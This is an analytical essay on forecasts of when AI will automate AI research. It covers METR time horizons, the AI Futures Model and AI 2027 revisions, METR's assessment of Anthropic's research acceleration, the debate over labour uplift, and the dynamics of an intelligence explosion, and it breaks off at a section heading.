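Equal multiples of task length may not be equal increases in difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking a human two minutes and tasks taking thirty are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A doubling time fitted to models that were improving within the easier range would be too short for later progress. Above half an hour, the relationship between length and difficulty is close to a straight line, which makes extrapolating from three hours somewhat more reliable.

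Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more generally that no measure of AI ability works like a thermometer, where each extra degree is the same amount of extra heat. Forecasters can extend a trend without equal units, as long as the trend continues. But the line on METR's chart is straight partly because of the scale METR chose, so there is less reason to expect it to stay straight.

### Effective compute and the AI Futures Model

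AI progress depends on computing power, researchers and ideas, but the calculation above treats it as depending only on time. The AI Futures Model instead measures progress in *effective compute*, the computing power a company would need to train an equally capable AI with today's methods. Effective compute grows when companies use more chips or find more efficient ways to train.

Suppose, for illustration, that effective compute grows tenfold a year and the time horizon doubles every four months. Each doubling then needs about 2.15 times as much effective compute, and the 9.3 doublings to one work-year need about 1,300 times as much. If that growth continues, the wait is 37 months, as before. If a shortage of money or electricity after two years slows growth to tenfold every two years, the last 3.3 doublings take eight months each and the wait becomes 51 months.

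The model also includes a feedback loop in which AI takes over more coding, research speeds up, and effective compute grows faster, which lets AI take over still more coding. After the automated coder arrives, the model tracks "research taste", meaning skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from them. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) arrives when AI matches the top human researcher's research taste. The model then continues to superintelligence, though the AI Futures Project has less confidence in this part.

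Nobody knows the right settings, so the group runs the model many times with values drawn from ranges that each forecaster considers plausible. The spread of results becomes the forecast. Only some of those ranges come from data, and the group describes the rest as intuitive guesses. The forecasters then adjust the result by hand. In December 2025, Lifland moved the median for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data.

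In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa counted 33 parameters in this detailed model and found that one of them, which controls whether doublings get quicker, could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa thinks time horizons are too poorly defined to settle that parameter's value. Kwa's alternative has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons. It assumes that AI could do a quarter to a half of AI research work in January 2026, that this fraction *f* follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, and that humans do everything else. If the AI's share takes almost no time, the work goes 1 ÷ (1 − *f*) times as fast, which is 1.33 to 2 times at the start and 100 times when *f* reaches 99%.

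Kwa's median date for 99% is in 2032. Dates after 2036 require both slow automation and steeply diminishing returns to research, so Kwa believes any reasonable model will put the SAR before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. This supports the AI Futures Model only somewhat, because Kwa built the alternative in about 15 hours from that model's components, with inputs that are "basically educated guesses" taken from other models and from asking around. Testing it on the past is probably impossible, because AI did so little AI research before 2025.

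### AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027* is a story supported by a forecasting model. In the story, an invented company called OpenBrain automates all its coding and then builds superintelligence during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote it one period at a time until they reached the ending, then discarded that draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and included many figures that readers could later check.

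The timelines model predicted when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, a more demanding milestone than the automated coder. A superhuman coder is as productive as a company's whole coding staff would be if everyone were as good as the best programmer, worked 30 times faster and had 30 copies. One version of the model extrapolated time horizons. With median settings, it predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 if each doubling was quicker than the last, and in September 2028 if not. Lifland distrusted the results enough to give 2030 as a personal median.

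When the group rebuilt the model in December 2025, the same milestone moved to December 2031. About two of the five extra years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would help before it fully automates coding, because the old model had left out diminishing returns to research and a bug had exaggerated the speed-up from partly capable AIs. Slower expected growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and so did accounting for the computing power that experiments need. Revised settings, mostly for time horizons, added the last year. The group said these corrections had changed its views more than any new evidence about AI.

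Then the dates started moving earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) switched to the larger set of tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and added results from new models. Kokotajlo's estimate of the doubling time fell from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland's fell to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much. In the worked example, the faster doubling time brings the three-year date forward by 16 months, and the lower requirement brings it forward by another six.

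| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

It's reasonable for forecasters to revise their estimates as evidence comes in, but a median that moves years later and then years earlier within twenty months shows how little any single edition can be relied on. The change in the last row is also bigger than it looks, because the SAR is a later milestone than the automated coder. Lifland's expectations therefore moved earlier by more than two years in less than three months.

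### Coding uplift and revenue

By August 2026 the group had accepted much of Kwa's objection. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses". They said it was unclear what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and that people disagreed strongly about whether doublings would get faster. They added two other ways to estimate how much effective compute the automated coder requires.

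Their favourite uses coding uplift, which is labour uplift for software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they assume that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. In the simplest version,

months to the automated coder = *D* × log₂[(required uplift − 1) ÷ (current uplift − 1)].

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. The excess over 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, giving a date of May 2028. Raising the required uplift to 32, the median in the full model, delays that date by less than four months. This low sensitivity to the requirement is the main advantage of using uplift instead of time horizons, for which plausible requirements run from a month to a century.

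The current uplift is a bigger source of doubt. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. A METR study's figure of 1.04, which Kokotajlo regarded as roughly the lowest plausible value, would push the date back to spring 2030. Kokotajlo set the doubling time at five months. Anthropic's surveys imply about two months, or three and a half after a correction for one unusually strong model, but he chose a longer time partly in deference to Lifland and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who both sensed that growth was slower.

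The other new method uses revenue. The leading AI company's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The forecasters extend this relationship and guess how much a company would be earning when it first had an automated coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company sets aside for customers. The forecasters also have little evidence for their guess about how much the company would be earning.

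With Kokotajlo's estimates, all three methods gave nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate groups would be. The methods differ only in how the model works out the effective compute that an automated coder needs, and they share its assumptions about chips, staff and the effects of automation. One person also chose the inputs for all three. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says in a note that the forecasters may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views", although they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs. Lifland did look at the simple uplift model's results first.

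As another check, Kokotajlo compared events with the story in *AI 2027*. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had put progress at about 65% of the story's pace. By August the estimate was about 75%, which would mean an automated coder in mid-2027.

The three forecasters still disagreed about how long an automated coder might take if progress was slow. Kokotajlo was 90% confident of one by April 2030, Brendan Halstead by January 2050 and Lifland by October 2070. Halstead thought the model was overconfident and lowered its estimate of the chance by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. A recent reason for such caution was that, until that summer, the model had not included the time it takes to train a new AI after finding a better method.

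### The forecast of November 2026

Twelve weeks later the group published a much earlier forecast. The largest single reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. From this Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. This is the main basis for their forecast of a SAR in 2027. They also give a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) arrives before 2028, again assuming no deliberate slowdown, and list several ways of getting to a date:

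| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend labour uplift as reported by staff | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing gain in research speed per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
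| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only the runs that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |

The two dates in the first row depend on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty about its settings. The two in the fourth row depend on when AI began to speed up research noticeably. Davidson's model gives superintelligence in about a year, but only if AI can keep improving its own software ever faster without extra chips. The SAR date is worked back from that estimate.

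The last method produces the earliest date and has the strangest basis. The forecasters keep only the runs in which AI is already speeding up progress 1.7 times in November 2026, and see when the SAR arrives in those. But even with the most aggressive settings, Kokotajlo's, fewer than 4% of the August runs showed that much acceleration by then, so the filter discards almost all of them. The runs that remain use extreme combinations of settings that nobody chose for being likely.

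When evidence is this improbable under a model, something unlikely may have happened, or the model or the evidence may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues mostly attribute the mismatch to errors in the model. They examined several explanations but reached no firm conclusion, so they are using a model they believe is wrong in some way they can't yet identify. They also acknowledge smaller weaknesses. For example, staff may overstate how much AI helps them, and the filtered model's date gets later if the runs must also match a much smaller speed-up in May.

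The 1.7 figure could also be too high. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere between 1.3 and 3, and it guessed that about 80% of the speed-up was due to AI. Tadepalli suspects that extra computing power for experiments accounts for much more of the speed-up than the forecast allows. If so, most of the dates in the table would move later, because nearly all the methods rely on METR's report or on other evidence from Anthropic. Six rows give roughly 2027, which is some reassurance that the arithmetic is right but very little that the evidence they share is reliable.

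### When the benchmark runs out

Trend models need a measure that keeps working as AI improves, but METR's tasks have been getting too easy. At the start of 2026, the best model had a 50% horizon of about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) extended the trend, added a little for a possible speed-up, and predicted 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months, Opus 4.6's horizon was estimated at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the model could already do nearly all of METR's tasks and few of the tasks were very long. The top of the interval is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, which is more than 14 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

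Longer tasks would help, but someone has to design them and pay skilled people to spend weeks on each one. Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR would have more or less given up by 2027, just when forecasters would most want to know whether the curve was bending upwards. METR has kept going so far. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested public models on abilities that matter for AI research, and concluded that these abilities are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

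METR's update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. This weakness matters more for the SAR than for the automated coder, since a SAR needs excellent judgement about which research is worth doing. A trend in tasks that a computer can mark is little help in predicting when AI will have that judgement.

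The tasks may also be tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons on METR's scale with horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's for the same models. The METR-style figures are Naam's estimates from ECI scores, not direct measurements by METR. A constant 33-fold gap would add five doublings to the worked example, or 20 months at four months each. Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would mean that horizons on real work are doubling more slowly and that the delay would be longer. But Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic, which has published less than the other two companies and is the source of most of the evidence for the November forecast.

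## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

AI companies know things that outsiders don't, such as how good their unreleased models are and how their researchers spend the day. Some of this became public in the autumn of 2026, when METR published its assessment of Anthropic, OpenAI published two studies of its own research staff, and Google DeepMind reported on research automation in its safety documents for Gemini 4. Other researchers gave AI agents complete research problems to see how far they would get alone.

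### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power for training, staff numbers and how much employees used AI. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic could turn down individual requests, and METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. The assessment therefore relies on the company's records and what its staff told METR.

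Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure near 1.3 times or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. A task is well-specified if someone can state it clearly and grade the result. Plenty of AI research isn't like that, so the finding doesn't mean Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast at everything.

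The public part of the case uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In METR's main analysis, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, so a year at the new pace equals about 23 months at the old one. The analysis includes models that Anthropic never released, which METR could date by when most employees got access to them.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump when Mythos arrived, with progress at the usual rate before and after. Including unreleased models makes a lasting change of pace look more likely and raises the estimate to 1.9, from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with one of its Haiku models. The distinction matters for forecasting. If a milestone was 36 months away at the old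 pace, a single jump worth six months brings it to 30 months away, while a lasting doubling of the pace brings it to 18.

The 95% confidence interval for the estimate of 1.9 runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or how to build the index. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

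When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the comparison misleading. Anthropic also had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, and any company recovering from one will seem to accelerate.

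### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out one possible cause of AI companies' acceleration, faster growth in the computing power used for training. METR thought that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

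That 80% is a guess that METR calls substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed about what caused the speed-up. One researcher told METR that testing an idea used to take a day or two of programming, so some experiments were never run, and that with AI people now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason.

The AI Futures Project's figure of 1.7 follows from these two estimates. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the excess over the old pace is 0.9. AI's 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Starting from METR's rounder figure of 2 gives 1.8, or 1.7 if the causes multiply instead of adding. The same calculation for METR's other estimates gives a much wider range:

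| Estimate for the period since October 2025 | Times the earlier pace | Months of earlier progress in one year | AI's own effect, if it caused 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 | 23 | 1.7 |
| Bottom of its 95% interval | 1.5 | 18 | 1.4 |
| Top of its 95% interval | 2.8 | 34 | 2.4 |
| Lowest alternative analysis | 1.1 | 13 | 1.1 |
| Highest alternative analysis | 2.9 | 35 | 2.5 |
| All developers' models included | 1.4 | 17 | 1.3 |

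Readers can't check the 80% themselves, because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication, and said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR kept control of its conclusions and the right to disclose when they depended on something Anthropic had cut. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, METR wrote that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

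The redacted parts include the reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the acceleration, and the analysis of what might stop it. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the full case is stronger than the public one. That may be right, since METR's conclusions go further than the benchmark data alone would justify. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure about it. The redacted material justifies taking METR's estimate more seriously than the public data would warrant, but it doesn't justify narrowing the range.

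### From twice the progress to ten times the work

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why AI must be speeding up researchers by far more than a factor of two if it is doubling the pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the unredacted version.

Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods, which count as software progress. Suppose software normally provides two-thirds of the improvement and training compute provides the rest. If training compute keeps growing at its usual rate, doubling the overall rate of improvement requires software progress to be (2 − ⅓) ÷ ⅔ = 2.5 times as fast. If software normally provides half, it has to be 3 times as fast. Cotra's own figure is also about 2.5 to 3, which was then widened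 to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and working faster doesn't give them any more of it. On the simple assumption that labour and experiments matter equally, software progress is proportional to

√(research labour × computing power for experiments).

If experiments stay on their usual path, labour has to rise by the square of the increase in software progress, which means between 4 and 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each further improvement takes more work. Allowing for that, Cotra makes a very uncertain guess that AI now gives Anthropic's researchers a labour uplift of around 10, meaning they work ten times faster than they would without it. Employees' own estimates averaged about 12.

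Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day that passes outside, so they would have to think, read, talk and type ten times faster. Giving each researcher nine assistants would usually achieve less, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. Cotra also concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy, which Anthropic had said it "may imminently meet".

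### Would Anthropic rather lose its researchers?

The economist Karthik Tadepalli at first largely agreed with METR and wrote an explainer saying so. About two weeks later, Tadepalli published several objections, including that an uplift of 7 to 12 has absurd consequences.

The figure of 12 comes from informal Slack polls in which Anthropic's staff used emoji reactions to show how much the latest model sped up their work. METR treats these polls as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised a more formal Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noted that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers about how much AI helps them. Tadepalli suspects that asking for a multiple also pushes the answers up, because someone who happily reports being 12 times as productive might hesitate to report being 1,100% more productive.

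When people estimate how much AI speeds them up, they may also think of their best day. Tadepalli wrote the explainer of METR's report in eight hours with AI, and thinks it would have taken a full working week without AI. That is a fivefold speed-up on one piece of writing, but it is little evidence of how much AI speeds up the rest of Tadepalli's job. To be 7 times faster overall, a researcher would have to do everything that used to fill an eight-hour day in 69 minutes, including meetings and deciding what to try next.

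To bring out what such an uplift would mean, Tadepalli asks what a company would give up to keep its AI. The calculation uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45.

If AI makes every researcher 7 times faster, the company would do equally well without AI only if it had about 11 times as much computing power for experiments. In other words, it would sooner lose 91% of that computing power than lose its AI. It would also sooner lose 98% of its researchers. This second figure fits a rule that working *n* times faster is worth as much as having *n*² times as many people, because large teams are hard to coordinate. Applying the same two rules to other uplifts gives:

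| Labour uplift from AI | Share of researchers a company would give up to keep AI | Share of experimental computing power it would give up |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 41% | 27% |
| 2 | 75% | 57% |
| 4 | 94% | 82% |
| 7 | 98% | 91% |
| 12 | 99% | 95% |

Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree to the trades in the bottom rows. OpenAI asked its own staff a similar question. The median researcher would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount, to use the best current AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Under the same rules, both answers imply a labour uplift of about 1.3, which would speed up overall progress by only 10–12%. Tadepalli thinks the true effect is only a little larger.

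The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI's question measures the gain over GPT-5.2, not over having no AI, so the 1.3 leaves out any speedup GPT-5.2 already gave researchers. But for the total to reach 7, GPT-5.2 alone would have to have made them more than five times faster. The trades in the bottom rows are also less reliable than they look. A formula that works for modest changes in staff may fail completely for a company that loses 98% of them, which may be part of why those trades seem absurd.

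Even so, it is hard to believe that research is getting done 12 times faster. Employees can be 12 times faster at the tasks they give to AI while the whole project speeds up much less, and extra experiments are worth less if they are the ones people used to skip. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached even a fourfold uplift, which Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines as AI being as useful as having staff do everything four times faster. He had expected AI to make overall progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times faster in 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

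Cotra and Tadepalli reason similarly about how labour turns into progress. Cotra accepts that AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress and concludes that the labour uplift must be enormous, while Tadepalli finds such an uplift impossible to believe and concludes that AI can't have doubled the pace. A smaller acceleration would remove most of the conflict. If the pace is 1.4 times the old one, as in METR's calculation with all developers' models, and AI caused 80% of the increase, then Greenblatt's formula implies a labour uplift of only about 2.

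### Computing power for experiments

The conflict would also ease if Anthropic's researchers had been running their experiments on many more chips. Tadepalli notes that METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but not for experiments. In Greenblatt's model, having twice as much computing power for experiments as the usual trend would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, without any help from AI.

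Tadepalli thinks it extremely likely that Anthropic has done something like this, because a company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas ready to test will want to give them more chips. This adjustment brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50% in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026). The effect is large because of how the formula treats computing power. To make software progress 2.5 times as fast, AI has to make researchers about 5.3 times faster if computing power for experiments stays on its usual path, but only 2.5 times faster if that computing power grows in proportion to the uplift.

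This is a good argument about incentives, but Tadepalli has no figures for how much computing power Anthropic's experiments used. Paying customers and training runs need the same chips, so a company that is short of chips can't simply give its researchers more. METR saw internal data on computing power and may have allowed for this when it guessed 80%, but its reasoning is redacted, so outsiders can't tell.

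How much of the speed-up is "due to AI" also depends on what that phrase means. If AI made researchers faster, and Anthropic bought more chips as a result, then in one sense AI caused the whole speed-up. But faster researchers and extra chips affect timelines differently. Better AI can speed up research again as soon as staff start using it, while more chips cost money and take time to build. If half of the acceleration needs extra chips, that half will last only as long as Anthropic can keep increasing its chip supply.

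### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI measured the same kind of change in its own research and described it more cautiously. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments. OpenAI warned that the pace of overall progress probably wouldn't increase as much as these measures, because research has many other possible bottlenecks. People still set the priorities and judged which results were worth pursuing.

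*OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, were doing three days of work for every day worked by its human researchers. If that work were as good as a person's, it would equal having four times as many researchers. Under the rule that matches Tadepalli's figures, a fourfold increase in staff gives a labour uplift of 2, well above the 1.3 from OpenAI's survey and far below Anthropic's 12. Since agents still need people to direct them and check their work, 2 is probably too high.

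In November OpenAI published a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). It covers research inputs (such as spending on agents), how researchers work, and research outputs. The results are very uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents working without help completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). Some researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of agents a day.

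Unevenness like this limits how much AI can speed up a whole project. If a project's time is split evenly between monitoring and difficult engineering, and AI reduces the monitoring time to zero, the project is only twice as fast. Further gains have to come from the engineering, where agents usually fail. This is one way impressive results on particular tasks can coexist with a modest overall gain.

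Google DeepMind's results are also less dramatic than Anthropic's. Tadepalli finds that the research-automation results in the Gemini 4 safety report resemble OpenAI's more than METR's picture of Anthropic. Google sets "critical capability levels", thresholds at which a model needs stronger safeguards, including one for automating AI research and one for accelerating it. The forecasting company FutureSearch notes that the documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists both as not reached. FutureSearch gives a roughly 30% chance that Google will report crossing such a threshold by late 2027.

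Google DeepMind also closed much of the gap between its public models and those of Anthropic and OpenAI, apparently with weaker models to help its researchers. Six months before Gemini 4, its best-known public model was far behind theirs, and Tadepalli had stopped counting it as a serious competitor. If AI's help with research now decided which company leads, the companies with the best internal models should have pulled further ahead instead.

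This is suggestive, but one company's recovery can have many causes. Google has a lot of money and computing power, and copying a leader's approach is usually easier than finding it. Public models are also a poor guide to the gap between companies when they hold back their best ones, and Tadepalli accepts that Google DeepMind is probably still behind internally. The comeback is evidence against the idea that AI-assisted research already gives its leaders an unbeatable advantage, but a competitor could catch up with Anthropic even if Anthropic were working much faster than before.

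### Giving AI the whole problem

All of these measurements are of people working with AI. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would have to do the research without people, and the early evidence of AI doing that is much less impressive.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies of this kind of independent work. Researchers with unpublished papers gave an AI agent the central question of each paper and later graded its work. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing power. They did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers rejected both results. Ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed this failure, because they mostly use narrow tasks with easily checked answers.

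These results don't contradict METR's. An AI that can't come up with a good research idea can still save a researcher days of programming. Brinsa writes that METR's account is mainly about AI helping people in this way, although staff described early signs of more independent work in some parts of model training. Two papers are a small sample, and Anthropic's researchers use internal models that outsiders can't test. But the case studies show a gap between helping with research and doing it, and a SAR has to be able to do the research itself.

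### What a speed-up says about dates

A measurement of the current pace of AI research doesn't give an arrival date without an estimate of how much work is left and some idea of whether the pace will change. Suppose that in November 2026 a SAR was six years away (an invented figure) at the pace of 2024 and 2025. Each row below makes a different assumption about what happens next.

| Pace from November 2026, compared with the old pace | Years until the SAR | Date |
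|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast in the first year, four times as fast in the second | 2 | Late 2028 |
| Twice as fast throughout | 3 | Late 2029 |
| 1.4 times as fast throughout | 4.3 | Early 2031 |
| Twice as fast for one year, then back to normal | 5 | Late 2031 |

Three of the four rows start from the same measurement, METR's doubling, but differ by three years. The measurement is still useful because it shows that AI is helping research, unless the true speed-up is at the very bottom of METR's range. It also gives trend models a starting value that modelers previously had to guess. The forecasters who revised their dates because of it had reason to, but they had to make their own assumptions about how far AI still had to go and whether the speed-up would grow.

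Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion too. Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But finding no obvious bottleneck doesn't show that none exists, because researchers often discover what was holding them back only after fixing something else.

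A measure that doesn't come from an AI company's own records would help, and revenue is one candidate. Todd finds in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing at a fairly steady 3 to 4 times a year, and Anthropic's at about 10 times. Combined growth sped up because Anthropic's share of the total rose, which could happen even if neither company's own growth was speeding up.

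The next year of AECI scores should be more informative. If the rise since October 2025 was mostly a recovery from a slow period, or a single jump, growth should slow towards its old rate. If AI is driving the acceleration and its effect is compounding, growth should speed up further. Continued growth at twice the old rate would be harder to interpret, because either AI or extra chips for experiments could produce it. To tell which, outsiders would need to know how much computing power Anthropic's researchers use for experiments.

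## Whether automated AI research would lead quickly to superintelligence

People who agree on how much AI speeds up research today can still differ by decades on when superintelligence will arrive, because they expect different things to happen once AI does nearly all the research. Some think progress would keep accelerating and become extremely fast within months. Others think it would speed up for a while and then meet obstacles that more or better AI researchers can't remove.

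### The feedback argument

The mathematician I. J. Good made the original argument in 1965 (Ord, 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*). He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one still, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

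In the modern version, the AI only has to be good at AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which better AI enlarges the research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better AI. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They focus on software because better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

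An AI company could run millions of automated researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ now. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). On one test of AI research ability, models produced about 500,000 tokens in up to eight hours of work. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens would be enough for 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models, and that none of the computing power would go to paying customers.

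Twenty million researchers wouldn't make research thousands of times faster, though, because they would duplicate each other's work and use up the easy ideas sooner. Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on how quickly these losses grow compared with the workforce.

### The returns formula

Cumulative research input is all the research effort that has gone into the field so far. Let *r* be the number of times software capability doubles each time this input doubles. Suppose *r* is 1 and the field has used 1,000 researcher-years. The next three doublings of capability take another 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 researcher-years. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before.

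With a fixed human staff, progress would therefore slow down. But if AI does the research on fixed hardware, every doubling of capability also doubles the workforce, which halves the time that a given amount of research takes. So

length of a doubling ÷ length of the one before = 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1).

If the first doubling takes four months, small differences in *r* soon become very large differences in dates:

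| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the one before | First five doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings (a 1,024-fold improvement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 4, 2.8, 2, 1.4, 1 | 13 months |
| 1 | Equally long | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 3 years and 4 months |
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 | 341 years |

Progress accelerates when *r* is above 1 but slows when *r* is below 1, even if AI does all the work. At *r* = 2, the time per doubling would shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into 14 months, which nobody expects to happen. Software can't improve beyond physical limits, so *r* has to fall below 1 eventually, but an intelligence explosion only requires it to stay above 1 for long enough.

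The formula also treats improvement as continuous, but a company has to train a new model before it can use it. Large training runs can take three months or more. Ord shows that capability can't become infinite by a fixed date unless the time each round of improvement takes shrinks towards zero, which seems highly unlikely. Progress could still be very fast. If four successive three-month rounds multiplied capability by 2, 4, 8 and 16, it would grow 1,024-fold in a year. Companies can also improve an existing model with further training instead of starting again. Long training runs are a good reason to distrust the 13 months in the table, but they don't rule out an explosion.

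### What r might be

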